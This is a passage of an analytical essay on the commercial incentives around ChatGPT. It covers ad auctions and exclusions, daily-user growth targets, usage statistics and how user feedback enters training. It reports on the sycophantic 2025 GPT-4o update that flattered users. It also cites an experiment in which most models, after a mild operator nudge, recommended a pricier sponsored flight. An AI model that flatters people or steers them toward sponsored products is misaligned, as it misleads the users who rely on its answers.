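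On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It said it had restored the model because some Plus and Pro subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models, and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". OpenAI had since used their feedback to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

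Some remaining users were intensely attached to GPT-4o. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who begged Altman to keep the model and others who tried to recreate it through the API, where it was still available. They complained that GPT-5.2 was colder, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards that discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on schedule.

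GPT-4o users were a larger share of the people who could choose the model than the 0.1% figure suggests. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that there were about 100,000 of them, assuming 100 million daily users. If OpenAI calculated the percentage from its 900 million weekly users, the number would be 900,000. ChatGPT had just over 50 million consumer subscribers at the time, so between about 0.2% and 1.8% of subscribers were choosing GPT-4o on a given day. If they all paid for Plus and all cancelled, OpenAI would lose between $24 million and $216 million a year, less than 1% of the $35 billion in revenue it projects for 2026.

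The return of GPT-4o supports the view that subscriptions reward attachment. OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers within a day, kept it from free users, and tried to give later models the warmth that people liked. But the paywall could have a more ordinary explanation, because paid plans already offered a wider choice of models and some subscribers wanted GPT-4o for practical reasons.

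The removal and the retirement count against the stronger claim that OpenAI cultivates attachment to keep people paying. A company with that plan would hardly have withdrawn its best-loved model overnight. OpenAI also knew about the attachment. Al-Sibai notes in *OpenAI Seems Really Confused About Why People Use ChatGPT* that Altman said the company had been "closely tracking" it for about a year. In February OpenAI accepted the anger of its most devoted users, but by then few were left and losing them cost little. The case would be more informative if OpenAI published how many GPT-4o users cancelled after each removal, compared with similar subscribers who used other models.

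## What advertising revenue rewards

Advertisers pay OpenAI when someone sees or clicks an ad, so ad revenue, unlike revenue from a flat fee, is tied to individual conversations. How much an extra conversation earns depends on its subject. Someone choosing a stroller is worth more to advertisers than someone discussing a bad day at work, and OpenAI keeps ads out of some conversations.

### How an ad reaches a conversation

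Ads can appear on the Free and Go plans, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. OpenAI doesn't show ads to users who say they are under 18, or whom it predicts to be under 18 from signs such as the time of day they use ChatGPT and the topics they discuss. Temporary Chats, which do not use or update ChatGPT's memory, also have no ads. The February test covered only logged-in adults, but the page now also mentions ads for logged-out users.

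Free users who turn ads off get fewer daily messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. When they reach a limit, ChatGPT may show a banner offering a paid plan or a return to ads. To keep chatting without waiting, they have to choose one of these options, both of which bring OpenAI revenue.

OpenAI also excludes conversations on many subjects. Under OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), last updated on November 20, some are off limits because they could embarrass an advertiser, such as those about weapons, gambling, political campaigns or armed conflict. Others are off limits because the user may be vulnerable:

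- emotional dependence on ChatGPT, including "exclusive attachment or displacement of human support"
- a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend, or serious mental distress
- personal vulnerability, such as grief, loneliness, relationship distress, unstable housing or serious financial hardship

Ads may still appear when one of these subjects comes up only in passing, because OpenAI considers whether the subject is central to the conversation.

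In October 2026 OpenAI described how it chooses an ad for the conversations that remain. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarizes the steps:

1. The system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses them to search for matching ads.
2. A language model interprets the chat and nominates candidates.
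3. Further checks test whether each candidate is eligible, relevant and likely to get a response. Filters apply OpenAI's policies and the advertiser's budget and targeting.
4. An auction decides which ad appears and what it costs.
5. A last check blocks ads that seem inappropriate or arrive too late to display.

A labeled ad appears below ChatGPT's response, and a separate model writes a neutral introduction to it. Ad matching uses the current chat, including ChatGPT's replies, and past chats and memory if the user allows it. Each response has at most one ad unit. MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* reports a test in which several advertisers share a unit, and OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced picture ads shown while ChatGPT generates an image.

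### The auction and the bill

An earlier version of OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* page for advertisers described a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". The current version omits that phrase, but OpenAI still tells users that it weighs relevance and bids.

In the usual form of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to stay in first place. Suppose someone asks for quick dinner ideas. A cookware shop bids $5 a click and has a relevance score of 0.5, which gives it 2.5 points. A meal-kit company bids $4 with a relevance score of 0.9, which gives it 3.6 points. The meal-kit company wins and pays about $2.78, because $2.78 × 0.9 is about 2.5, the shop's score. A less relevant advertiser can still win by bidding enough, as the cookware shop would have done with any bid above $7.20. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's exact formula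 may differ. When OpenAI launched the test in February, it said it would show the most relevant ad first and did not mention bids.

Advertisers originally paid for each thousand views. In May, OpenAI added the option to pay per click. *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) explains that many conversations are "active and decision-oriented" and that a click suggests the ad helped someone move forward. Advertisers can also ask the system to aim for conversions, meaning purchases, sign-ups or similar actions after an ad, and in one version of this arrangement they still pay only for clicks. OpenAI reported that by the end of August, most campaigns were bidding for clicks or outcomes.

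That change affects how much OpenAI earns from engagement. When advertisers pay by view, OpenAI earns money from any response with an ad, even if the person ignores it. When they pay by click, OpenAI earns nothing unless someone clicks the ad, so conversations with people who don't want to buy anything bring in much less revenue.

### When another response pays for itself

Advertising revenue is the product of three quantities:

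ad revenue = responses × ad share × revenue per ad shown

The ad share is the fraction of responses that carry an ad. Suppose, for illustration, that advertisers pay $4 a click and people click on one in every 100 ads they see. Each ad shown then earns 4 cents on average. If a response costs 1 cent to compute, further chat makes money only when the ad share is above a quarter.

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* page for advertisers recommends a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5, and the $4 is the midpoint of that range. Advertisers may pay less, because the winner of a second-price auction usually pays less than it bid. OpenAI publishes neither an average click rate nor the ad share, so the table below gives the break-even ad share for several possible values, still assuming a response costs 1 cent.

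| Clicks per 100 ads shown | At $3 a click | At $4 a click | At $5 a click |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 33% | 25% | 20% |
| 2 | 17% | 12.5% | 10% |

Total ad revenue gives a rough idea of how far ChatGPT is from these thresholds. If the roughly 1.1 billion weekly users who do not pay matched the August 2025 average of 30 messages a week, they would send about 1.7 trillion messages a year. At December's pace of $3 billion a year, ad revenue would then be less than 0.2 cents per response. If each ad shown earned 4 cents, between 4% and 5% of responses would carry one.

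By this estimate, ads cover about a sixth of the assumed computing cost, so OpenAI loses money on the average free response. Free users may send fewer messages than the overall average, which would raise the ad revenue from each response. Even if they sent half as many, ads would bring in about 0.35 cents a response.

The conclusion depends more on the computing cost. At $4 a click and one click per 100 ads, a drop in that cost from 1 cent to a quarter of a cent would lower the break-even ad share from 25% to about 6%, close to the estimated share. Cheaper computing could therefore remove much of OpenAI's current financial reason not to encourage idle chat on the Free plan.

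A shortage of ads also limits how much OpenAI earns from longer conversations. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported agreements with two companies whose software lets advertisers buy space across many websites. As long as OpenAI has more ad space than advertisers want, longer conversations mostly add unfilled space, though this would change if demand caught up.

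OpenAI could raise the ad share instead, but more ads may drive people away. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026), a study of how consumers respond to different ways of paying for AI, finds that people like ad-supported service as a compromise between free and subscription plans, but that intrusive ads provoke negative feelings and reduce engagement. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* proposes that a provider should show an ad only when the ad earns more than the future revenue it puts at risk. For instance, if a subscriber is worth $170, an ad that lowers a user's chance of subscribing by just one in a thousand costs the provider 17 cents in expected revenue, so the provider loses money if the ad earns only 4 cents.

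### Shopping, small talk and emotional conversations

Averages hide large differences between conversations. The two conversations below are invented, and both use the earlier price of $4 a click and cost of 1 cent a response.

| | Choosing a dishwasher | An evening of small talk |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 10 minutes | 2 hours |
| Responses | 8 | 60 |
| Ads shown | 4 | 3 |
| Clicks per 100 ads shown | 3 | 0.5 |
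| Ad revenue | 48 cents | 6 cents |
| Computing cost | 8 cents | 60 cents |
| Result for OpenAI | Gains 40 cents | Loses 54 cents |

An extra hour of small talk would increase the loss, while another short conversation about an appliance would bring in another 40 cents. Ads sold by the click therefore reward conversations in which people want to buy something, rather than time spent in itself.

A longer shopping conversation can still help OpenAI. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a model that interprets what people want across several turns of a conversation. A person who has mentioned a budget, a kitchen size and a dislike of noise is easier to match with a dishwasher than one who has typed a single question. OpenAI gains from follow-up questions that draw out these details, and those questions often help the user too.

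The exclusions remove direct ad revenue from many emotional conversations. If someone talks with ChatGPT about loneliness for two hours and the system recognizes the subject, OpenAI pays for the computing and earns no ad revenue. This differs from a business that can sell ads beside anything that holds attention. The policy also describes unhealthy use more concretely than OpenAI's statements about "healthy engagement" do, since it treats exclusive attachment and the replacement of human support as warning signs.

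However, the exclusion applies to conversations rather than people, so someone who depends on ChatGPT emotionally can still see ads when asking it about recipes or running shoes. The more habitually that person uses ChatGPT, the more of these other conversations they are likely to have. Emotional conversations could therefore raise ad revenue by bringing people back, even if no ads appear in them. OpenAI could test this by checking whether people who begin to confide in ChatGPT later use it more for shopping, but it has published no such comparison.

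Advertising also rewards a larger audience. Every new user asks some questions about products, and advertisers want to reach as many potential customers as they can. In its October announcement to advertisers, OpenAI cited ChatGPT's number of weekly users, which depends very little on how long each visit lasts.

The advertising incentive most directly relevant to what ChatGPT tells people is to steer them towards shopping. If someone asks how to sleep better, ChatGPT might suggest a regular bedtime or bring up mattresses. Because the ad system analyzes ChatGPT's replies, mentioning mattresses may create a better opportunity to show an ad. OpenAI could benefit from this even if no advertiser influenced the reply.

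Language models can favor a seller when their operator wants them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which, after a mild nudge from the operator, most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The paper then tests prompts that users could add to protect themselves. The best of these cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models, and to zero across two OpenAI models. These experiments measure how models respond to instructions, not whether OpenAI gives ChatGPT such instructions. They suggest that operators could easily introduce steering, and that users could often defeat it with the right prompt.

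### Zoë Hitzig's argument from Facebook's history

Hitzig worked at OpenAI for two years on how the company built and priced its models and on early safety policies. She resigned the week the ad test began and explained why in a New York Times essay, which DT Next republished. She objects to building advertising on what she calls "an archive of human candor that has no precedent". People have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, she writes, partly because they thought it had no hidden agenda. She does not think ads are immoral, and she accepts that AI is expensive to run.

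Hitzig expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but worried that later ones would not, because advertising gives the company "strong incentives to override its own rules". She cites Facebook, which promised early on that users would control their data and vote on policy changes. It later abolished the votes, and the US Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes it had presented as giving people more control in fact made private information public. Hitzig says Facebook gradually abandoned its promises because it depended on ads, which made engagement the most profitable goal.

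Facebook's history is good evidence that a company can abandon voluntary promises when keeping them costs it money, and that users may be unable to stop it. It is weaker evidence about which promises OpenAI will abandon. OpenAI's ad revenue currently depends more on shopping conversations than on attention in general, and most of its consumer revenue still comes from subscribers, who can cancel if they lose trust in it. These protections could weaken if advertising grows and OpenAI changes how it charges for ads.

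OpenAI's ad business has changed in the direction that Hitzig feared. Bids now influence which ad appears, and people who are not logged in may see ads. OpenAI promised safeguards against narrow targeting in February, and by August it was offering advertisers "custom audiences", which in online advertising usually means lists of specific people a company wants to reach. None of these changes clearly breaks a published principle, since the safeguards may still apply and OpenAI had said that the program would evolve. But each makes ads more valuable to advertisers, and OpenAI made them all within ten months.

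Hitzig also thinks OpenAI may have begun pursuing engagement before it introduced ads. She cites reports that the company optimizes for daily active users, and says it probably does so by encouraging the model to flatter people. Employees' accounts provide good evidence of an internal goal for daily users, but the claim about flattery is her inference.

She proposes three alternatives: a surcharge on businesses that use AI to replace paid work, which would fund free access for everyone else; a board with binding power over the use of conversations for advertising; and a trust or cooperative that controls users' data on their behalf. The surcharge could remove the need for ads. The other two would restrict how OpenAI targets ads but would do little to reduce its incentive to encourage frequent visits, which it can do without using private data for advertising.

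### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI's main defense is that the ad system cannot influence ChatGPT's answers. EconoTimes reports that the ad system and ChatGPT run on separate services, models and code, so a failure on the advertising side does not delay a reply. According to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI details how ads will work in ChatGPT*, OpenAI executive Asad Awan said the model has no information about whether an ad is present unless the user asks about the ad.

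If OpenAI's own descriptions of its software are accurate, an advertiser cannot pay to change an answer. But those descriptions don't cover how OpenAI chooses which model to release. Suppose it tests two versions, and users click on more ads with the version that mentions products more often. If managers release that version for this reason, advertising has shaped ChatGPT's answers even though the two systems remain completely separate. Researchers could look for signs of this by asking ChatGPT the same everyday questions each month and counting how often it mentions products.

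The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubts that advertisers will remain satisfied with a labeled box when ChatGPT's appeal lies in personal conversation. OpenAI has since announced a test of a conversational ad format, Sponsored Agents, in *Reimagining advertising with AI* (September 2026). After clicking an ad, people can talk with the business's own AI agent. The business still has no say in ChatGPT's answers.

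OpenAI also says it puts trust before money. Awan said on the company's podcast that user trust ranks above user value, advertiser value and revenue. The user help page still includes the January principle without qualification, "We don't optimize for time spent". In August, OpenAI called protecting people's trust its "North Star". Constantin's December report on Brockman's instructions to staff used the same phrase for revenue. A company can pursue both for a long time without conflict, so the ranking can be tested only when they do conflict, for instance if OpenAI rejects a profitable ad format because it reduces users' trust. OpenAI has not described such a decision.

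The third reply is that ads have done no measurable harm. In March OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few people dismissed the ads. In August it said that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong". It gave no figures either time, and did not explain what it had asked users or whom it had compared them with. The March claim covered about six weeks of a test in one country. A low dismissal rate might also mean that people did not notice the ads.

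Even an accurate result would address only part of Hitzig's worry, because trust surveys measure whether people believe ChatGPT's answers, not whether they should. If ChatGPT began to favor shopping in ways that nobody noticed, trust would not change.

Some outside evidence suggests that advertising can make people more wary of AI. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) cites an experiment in which people trusted the AI less and saw it as less neutral when a product they had asked about carried an advertising notice. It also cites a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants, 27% of whom said ads would make them less willing to use personalization. Neither result contradicts OpenAI's, because the experiment put the notice on the recommended product itself and the survey asked people to predict their own behavior.

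### Ads and subscriptions in economic models

Ichihashi and Kim's *Addictive Platforms* (2023) makes a well-known economic argument for subscriptions. In their model, each platform chooses how addictive to make its service, and people then decide which platforms to join and how to divide their attention among them. A more addictive service is worth less to its users overall, but once they have joined, they get more out of each additional bit of attention they give it. Culverhouse College of Business' *How Does Competition Interact with Addictive Social Media Platforms and Their Users?* gives intrusive notifications and low-quality news feeds as examples of tactics that hold attention while making a service worse.

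An invented example shows why charging users can make a platform less addictive. In the example, ads earn 20 cents for every hour of use.

| Per user each month | Plain version | Addictive version |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of use | 10 | 30 |
| Value of the service to the user | $20 | $8 |
| Ad revenue | $2 | $6 |
| Highest fee the user would accept | $20 | $8 |

A platform funded only by ads earns more from the addictive version, and people still join because it is free and has some value to them. A platform that can charge a fee earns more from the plain version, because making the service worse lowers the price people will pay. It would choose the plain version even if it could also show ads, because it would earn $22 rather than $14.

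Users are not necessarily better off with a paid, less addictive service. In the example, the fee takes the whole $20 that the plain service is worth to them, whereas the free addictive service leaves them $8 ahead. In an earlier draft, Ichihashi and Kim (2021) similarly say that people may be better off with free services even though these are more addictive. They also find that competition can make matters worse when attention is scarce, because each platform tries to take people's time from the others. Limits on use could make platforms less addictive.

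The model only partly fits ChatGPT. In the model, ad revenue comes from attention, but OpenAI's ads mostly earn money from clicks, and many of the conversations most likely to create dependence carry no ads. Advertising therefore gives OpenAI less reason to make ChatGPT addictive than the model implies. The model's case for subscriptions is also weaker for ChatGPT, because it depends on people recognizing that a service is bad for them before they agree to pay. Someone who enjoys being flattered may value ChatGPT more for it and pay willingly.

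Most ChatGPT users do not pay, so they have no subscription to cancel if the product gets worse. If they leave, OpenAI loses only their ad revenue, possible future subscriptions and part of its audience. Concern about cancellations by paying users may protect free users as well, to the extent that both groups use the same models and features.

Ji and colleagues model a company that, like OpenAI, sells both subscriptions and ads. The company has no competitors and chooses the quality, number of ads and price of each plan, knowing that ads make its answers less useful. In the model, ads can pay for useful service to people who would otherwise get none, which supports OpenAI's argument that advertising widens access. But the middle plans become worse, and the company can charge more for the ad-free plan without improving it.

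This happens because people compare the plans. Suppose Plus is worth $30 a month to someone, and Go, which costs $8, is worth $18. Go leaves that person $10 ahead, so they would switch to it if Plus cost more than $20. If ads reduce the value of Go to $14, it leaves them only $6 ahead, and OpenAI can charge up to $24 for Plus. Ads on Go can therefore raise subscription revenue as well as advertising revenue, without anyone using ChatGPT more.

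Ji and colleagues also assume that better answers make ads more valuable, because a more capable model identifies more precisely what a person wants. They acknowledge that existing studies do not measure this effect directly. If the assumption holds, advertising gives OpenAI a reason to improve ChatGPT and not just to keep people using it. *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026) also examines companies that sell both access and ads, and warns that lax regulation of advertising may weaken their incentive to invest in quality. In some versions of Ji and colleagues' model, users do best under a moderate limit on ads, which keeps answers useful while leaving enough revenue to pay for them.

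## User growth targets inside OpenAI

OpenAI set targets for user numbers before it sold any advertising. ChatGPT's first ads appeared in February 2026, three years after the company began measuring use in detail and about four months after managers gave staff a goal for daily active users.

### From measurement to management

OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023, a few months after releasing ChatGPT. Until then, it had cared mainly about whether its demonstrations impressed people, as the image generator DALL-E had. Turley, by contrast, had worked at Dropbox and Instacart, and joined OpenAI in 2022 to help it develop products that would make money, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Some colleagues questioned the tracking, but OpenAI continued it and later bought the measurement company. By April 2025, when the product team was updating ChatGPT's default model,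 the share of people who came back each day or week had become an important measure for the team.

Employees outside that team heard about the figures too. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), describes internal dashboards that tracked daily active users. A longer version, reprinted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), says that OpenAI tracked how much GPT-4o added to the daily count and promoted the results at staff meetings and on Slack. One person who had worked on the model called the increase "a 'wow' bump". The recollection is anonymous and gives no number, but it fits the other accounts of how closely OpenAI watched daily use.

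Palazzolo and Muppidi report in *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?* that OpenAI wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use ChatGPT Agent, a feature that carries out tasks on a person's behalf. The feature launched in July 2025 and missed that goal. Someone who hands a task to an agent may spend less time in ChatGPT, so this target rewarded adoption of a tool rather than long chats.

### The October 2025 Code Orange

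According to PPC Land, OpenAI ranks urgent problems as yellow, orange or red. It declared a code orange in the spring of 2025 to deal with sycophancy and another in October to speed up ChatGPT's growth.

Growth had slowed after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. The Information reports that users complained that the model was colder than GPT-4o and that its abilities had improved less than they expected. At the same time, Google's new image generator, Nano Banana, became very popular, and Google's Gemini app briefly replaced ChatGPT at the top of the app store.

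Turley announced the Code Orange to all employees, writing that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He said the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo of goals, including a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute this account to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack. The Wall Street Journal separately reported an October code orange about growth, which supports the existence of the campaign, but only The New York Times reported the 5% figure. The remark about the safer chatbot is the reporters' paraphrase, so Turley himself may not have connected its safety with its poor reception. He may have been describing a model that people found dull.

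OpenAI's published reply, Wong's statement about "healthy engagement", did not address the 5% goal. OpenAI was also working on safety at the time. In October it said that GPT-5's responses now fell short of its mental health guidelines 65% less often.

The target was low compared with ChatGPT's earlier growth. Weekly users had doubled between February and October 2025, or about 9% a month on average. A 5% rise in daily users between mid-October and the end of December would be only about 2% a month. Weekly and daily users can grow at different rates, but managers seem to have feared that daily use was leveling off, unless the memo meant 5% on top of expected growth.

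OpenAI has not said whether it met the goal. Friar's statement in January 2026 that daily users were at an all-time high does not show that it did, because a 1% rise would also have set a record.

### What a daily-user target rewards

Over a month, the average number of daily active users depends on two quantities:

average daily users = people who use ChatGPT that month × average days each person uses it ÷ days in the month

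The length of a visit does not appear in this formula, and neither does the number of visits in a day.

Suppose 1,000 people each use ChatGPT on 12 days of a 30-day month, for 10 minutes on each of those days. The table compares some ways their use could change.

| Change | Average daily users | Total minutes in the month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 120,000 |
| Everyone stays twice as long | 400 | 240,000 |
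| 50 more people join, with the same habits | 420 | 126,000 |
| Everyone comes on 0.6 more days | 420 | 126,000 |
| Everyone comes on 0.6 more days but stays half as long | 420 | 63,000 |

Doubling the length of visits does not bring OpenAI closer to its Code Orange goal of 5% more daily users. In the last row of the table, the company meets that goal while time spent falls by almost half, so the goal did not contradict OpenAI's denial about time spent.

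The goal also requires very little extra use from each person, since 0.6 days a month is about one more day every seven weeks. Better search, faster replies, useful reminders, or a model that makes people feel slightly better about themselves could each achieve that.

In some conversations, a daily-user target works against good advice. Someone might ask ChatGPT every evening whether a friend is angry with them. Reassuring them each time may bring them back the next evening, while persuading them to call the friend may leave them no reason to return, which would lower the number of daily users. For many practical questions, the target rewards good answers, since a wrong answer about a tax form, for example, gives people a reason to use another product next time. The overall effect depends on how much of each kind of use ChatGPT has.

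In the trial of its April 2025 update, OpenAI saw users return more often to a sycophantic model. Six months later, in an October memo, it made increasing daily users a formal goal. The memo also contained other goals that are not public, one of which may have guarded against releasing another sycophantic model.

### The December code red

On Monday, December 1, 2025, Altman raised OpenAI's internal alert to its highest level, "code red". In a memo, he called on staff for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He told them to delay work on advertising and autonomous agents, and wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks.

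Altman asked for several improvements that would help almost any user. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a 'code red'* lists greater speed, reliability and personalization, and the ability to handle a wider range of questions. OpenAI temporarily moved staff between teams and held daily calls about progress.

The memo's first priority, however, was to improve the model through "better use of user signals". As an example, Altman said OpenAI "should be at the top of things like LM arena". LM Arena is a public website where people put the same question to two models and choose the answer they prefer. A high rank shows that people like a model's answers at first reading, but not that the answers are right. GPT-4o had reached the top of the ranking in 2024, after OpenAI trained it on very large numbers of similar choices by ChatGPT users.

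According to the Journal, Altman believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this kind of training and could now benefit from it, mainly through the rise in daily users. The reporters inferred some of this, but the phrase about user signals is quoted directly from the memo.

The code red is better documented than the Code Orange. The Journal obtained the memo, Bloomberg confirmed parts of it through its own sources, and OpenAI executives discussed the alarm in public. Lightcap, the chief operating officer, called it "a way of forcing company focus" and said many businesses raise such alarms from time to time (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says 'code red' will force the company to focus*). Turley said his team was focusing on growing ChatGPT and making it feel "more intuitive and personal".

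A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI balances users' feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing, so that it can make ChatGPT warmer "without it becoming overly agreeable". The company also said it had changed its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. The strength of these safeguards depends on what OpenAI does when users' feedback conflicts with reviewers' judgment. In April 2025, it had released the sycophantic update despite its own specialists' doubts.

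The memo also revealed a disagreement about OpenAI's purpose. Simo and Friar had pressed the company to put more resources into ChatGPT, while many researchers preferred to work on more advanced systems that did less for ordinary users. A spokeswoman denied any conflict, saying OpenAI intends to spread the benefits of its research through wide adoption. Still, executives overruled some employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2 before its December release.

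The delay to advertising shows that Altman was willing to postpone revenue to protect ChatGPT's popularity, though OpenAI showed the first ads only ten weeks after the memo. OpenAI was already planning to sell ads when it set its late-2025 growth goals, so the prospect of ad revenue may have made each additional user seem more valuable. But ads cannot explain why the company began tracking return visits in 2023, or why a slowdown in use alarmed its leaders before it sold ads.

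Competition and the cost of computing better explain the user growth targets. In the summer and fall of 2025, OpenAI signed deals for up to $1.4 trillion of data centers, chips and other infrastructure. It could pay for them only if revenue kept growing very fast or investors kept supplying money, and a rising user count helped persuade investors that the revenue would come. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Friar lists user growth first among the kinds of evidence the company bases its investment decisions on.

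### The goal of one billion weekly users

OpenAI missed its best-known target, which was one billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025. The Information reported 910 million weekly users in early 2026, a record for ChatGPT but 9% short of the target.

OpenAI's leaders told investors around that time that growth had recovered. They credited GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had a warmer personality and did better on workplace tasks. This is the clearest sign that they saw warmth as a source of growth, and it matches Turley's complaint in October that the previous version was not connecting. But it is poor evidence that warmth caused the recovery, because OpenAI had changed the models' abilities at the same time and executives addressing investors have reason to credit their own decisions for a recovery.

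In February 2026, Altman told staff that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to a CNBC report cited by The Decoder. If he meant weekly users, growth soon slowed. At 10% a month, ChatGPT would have passed a billion by April, but The Information reported that internal figures showed it still just short of a billion seven months after the original deadline.

Friar announced on July 31 that OpenAI's models had reached "more than one billion active users". CTV News reported this as passing the milestone, although the phrase did not mention ChatGPT or specify a period. In a later post, OpenAI claimed more than one billion weekly users, but across all its products. Its October count of 1.2 billion for ChatGPT confirmed that ChatGPT had passed the milestone.

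A weekly user target requires even less use from each person than a daily one, so it mainly rewards reaching new people and keeping occasional users. OpenAI's leaders forecast 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030, about a third of the world's population, which would more than double the current audience. A flattering personality could help if it encouraged people to recommend ChatGPT or kept them from leaving, but so could free access, better translation and availability in more countries.

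By late 2026, stalled revenue growth had replaced user growth as OpenAI's most urgent problem. Faisal reports that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users on December 2, the same rounded figure as in October. User growth may therefore have slowed too, though rounding could hide an increase of several percent.

More frequent visits to ChatGPT would not directly fix the revenue problem. Forlini attributes part of the problem to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, including among programmers, and to strong competition for business customers. Landymore adds that existing customers had not increased their spending. OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing" and becoming more diversified. It reportedly had $130 billion on its balance sheet and was projected to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, so it does not have to choose whatever raises money fastest.

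Brockman's instruction in December to put revenue ahead of user numbers could weaken the incentive to increase daily visits for their own sake. A free user who asks one question a day and never clicks an ad or subscribes adds to the user count but brings in almost no revenue. Under a revenue goal, staff have more reason to turn that person into a subscriber or a shopper. Frequent use can help with both, so the daily count will probably remain important.

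### What OpenAI's usage data show

OpenAI publishes some figures on how individuals use ChatGPT, but not the daily counts its managers follow. In June 2026, it reported that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Friar repeated both figures in July as evidence that people use the technology "more deeply" as they gain confidence in it.

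The increase in messages comes from a narrow group. OpenAI sampled 0.1% of users who opened accounts between October 15, 2025, and May 1, 2026, and followed them until the end of May. Only people who joined before December could have reached six months by then. These users started using ChatGPT around the Code Orange, and their first months included the code red and the release of warmer models. They may have sent more messages because they had learned what ChatGPT could do, because OpenAI had improved it, or because they had formed a habit, and the data cannot separate these causes.

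OpenAI left out people who sent no messages in their first 28 days, but did not explain how it counted those who stopped later. The counting method could make a large difference. For example, if ten new users each send 10 messages a day, and then five quit while the other five increase to 15, the average among those who remain rises by 50%, but the group's total falls by 25%.

The doubling in kinds of task doesn't show that people use ChatGPT for twice as many things in a given month, because the measure is cumulative. OpenAI sorts messages into 53 categories and counts every category a person has ever used, so the number cannot fall. Someone who tries four categories in the first month and four others once each over the next five months will have doubled their total, even if they now use only one.

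*ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that work's share of requests on individual plans fell from 51.6% in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026. About three quarters of requests on the Free plan and 57.6% of those on Go were unrelated to work. These are the two plans that carry ads, and Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) suggested that the shift toward personal use could help OpenAI's advertising business.

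People used ChatGPT more for work even as work's share of messages fell. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, an article on an earlier OpenAI study, reports that non-work messages grew about eightfold between June 2024 and July 2025, while work messages more than tripled. If each kind started at 50 messages, there would be 400 non-work messages and 150 work messages a year later, and work's share would fall from 50% to 27%.

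The earlier study's figures also cannot be compared directly with the newer ones, because OpenAI has since enlarged its sample to a million messages a month and revised its figures for earlier months. The study put the non-work share at about 73% in July 2025, and OpenAI now gives 67.8% for September 2026, but this difference is not evidence that work use has recovered.

The newer data cover only the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges that leaving out business plans and the coding agent Codex probably understates work and technical use. Some of the fall may therefore come from people moving their work to accounts their employers pay for.

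"Non-work" use includes more than companionship, such as requests for a recipe or help with a child's fever. Since March 2025 the largest single topic has been practical guidance, as one would expect if people mostly return because ChatGPT helps them. But a model can flatter someone while giving practical guidance, for instance by praising a poor business plan, and a classifier that sorts messages by topic would not detect the flattery.

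OpenAI's data cover messages and topics, but not time spent, return rates or whether answers were helpful. Outsiders therefore cannot use the data to tell whether OpenAI met its 5% goal, or whether people came back more often after it made ChatGPT warmer. OpenAI could answer the second question by publishing A/B test results that show how each version affected daily return rates and how accurate its answers were.

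## How user reactions enter model training

OpenAI's usage targets can change what ChatGPT says only if data about users influences the model's development. OpenAI uses users' reactions as a reward during training and considers them again when it decides which version to release.

### From a click to a changed model

The company's fullest account of the process is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post about the withdrawn GPT-4o update. OpenAI starts with a base model that has learned to predict text, then trains it on examples of ideal answers by people or existing models. After that comes reinforcement learning, which repeats these steps many times:

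1. The model receives a prompt and generates answers.
2. Reward signals score each answer. They cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, the Model Spec and whether users like the answer.
3. The weights that OpenAI has chosen determine how much each signal counts.
4. The training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

No user has clicked on the answers that the model generates in training. Developers therefore usually train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict how people would react. When the data are choices between two answers, a common formula is:

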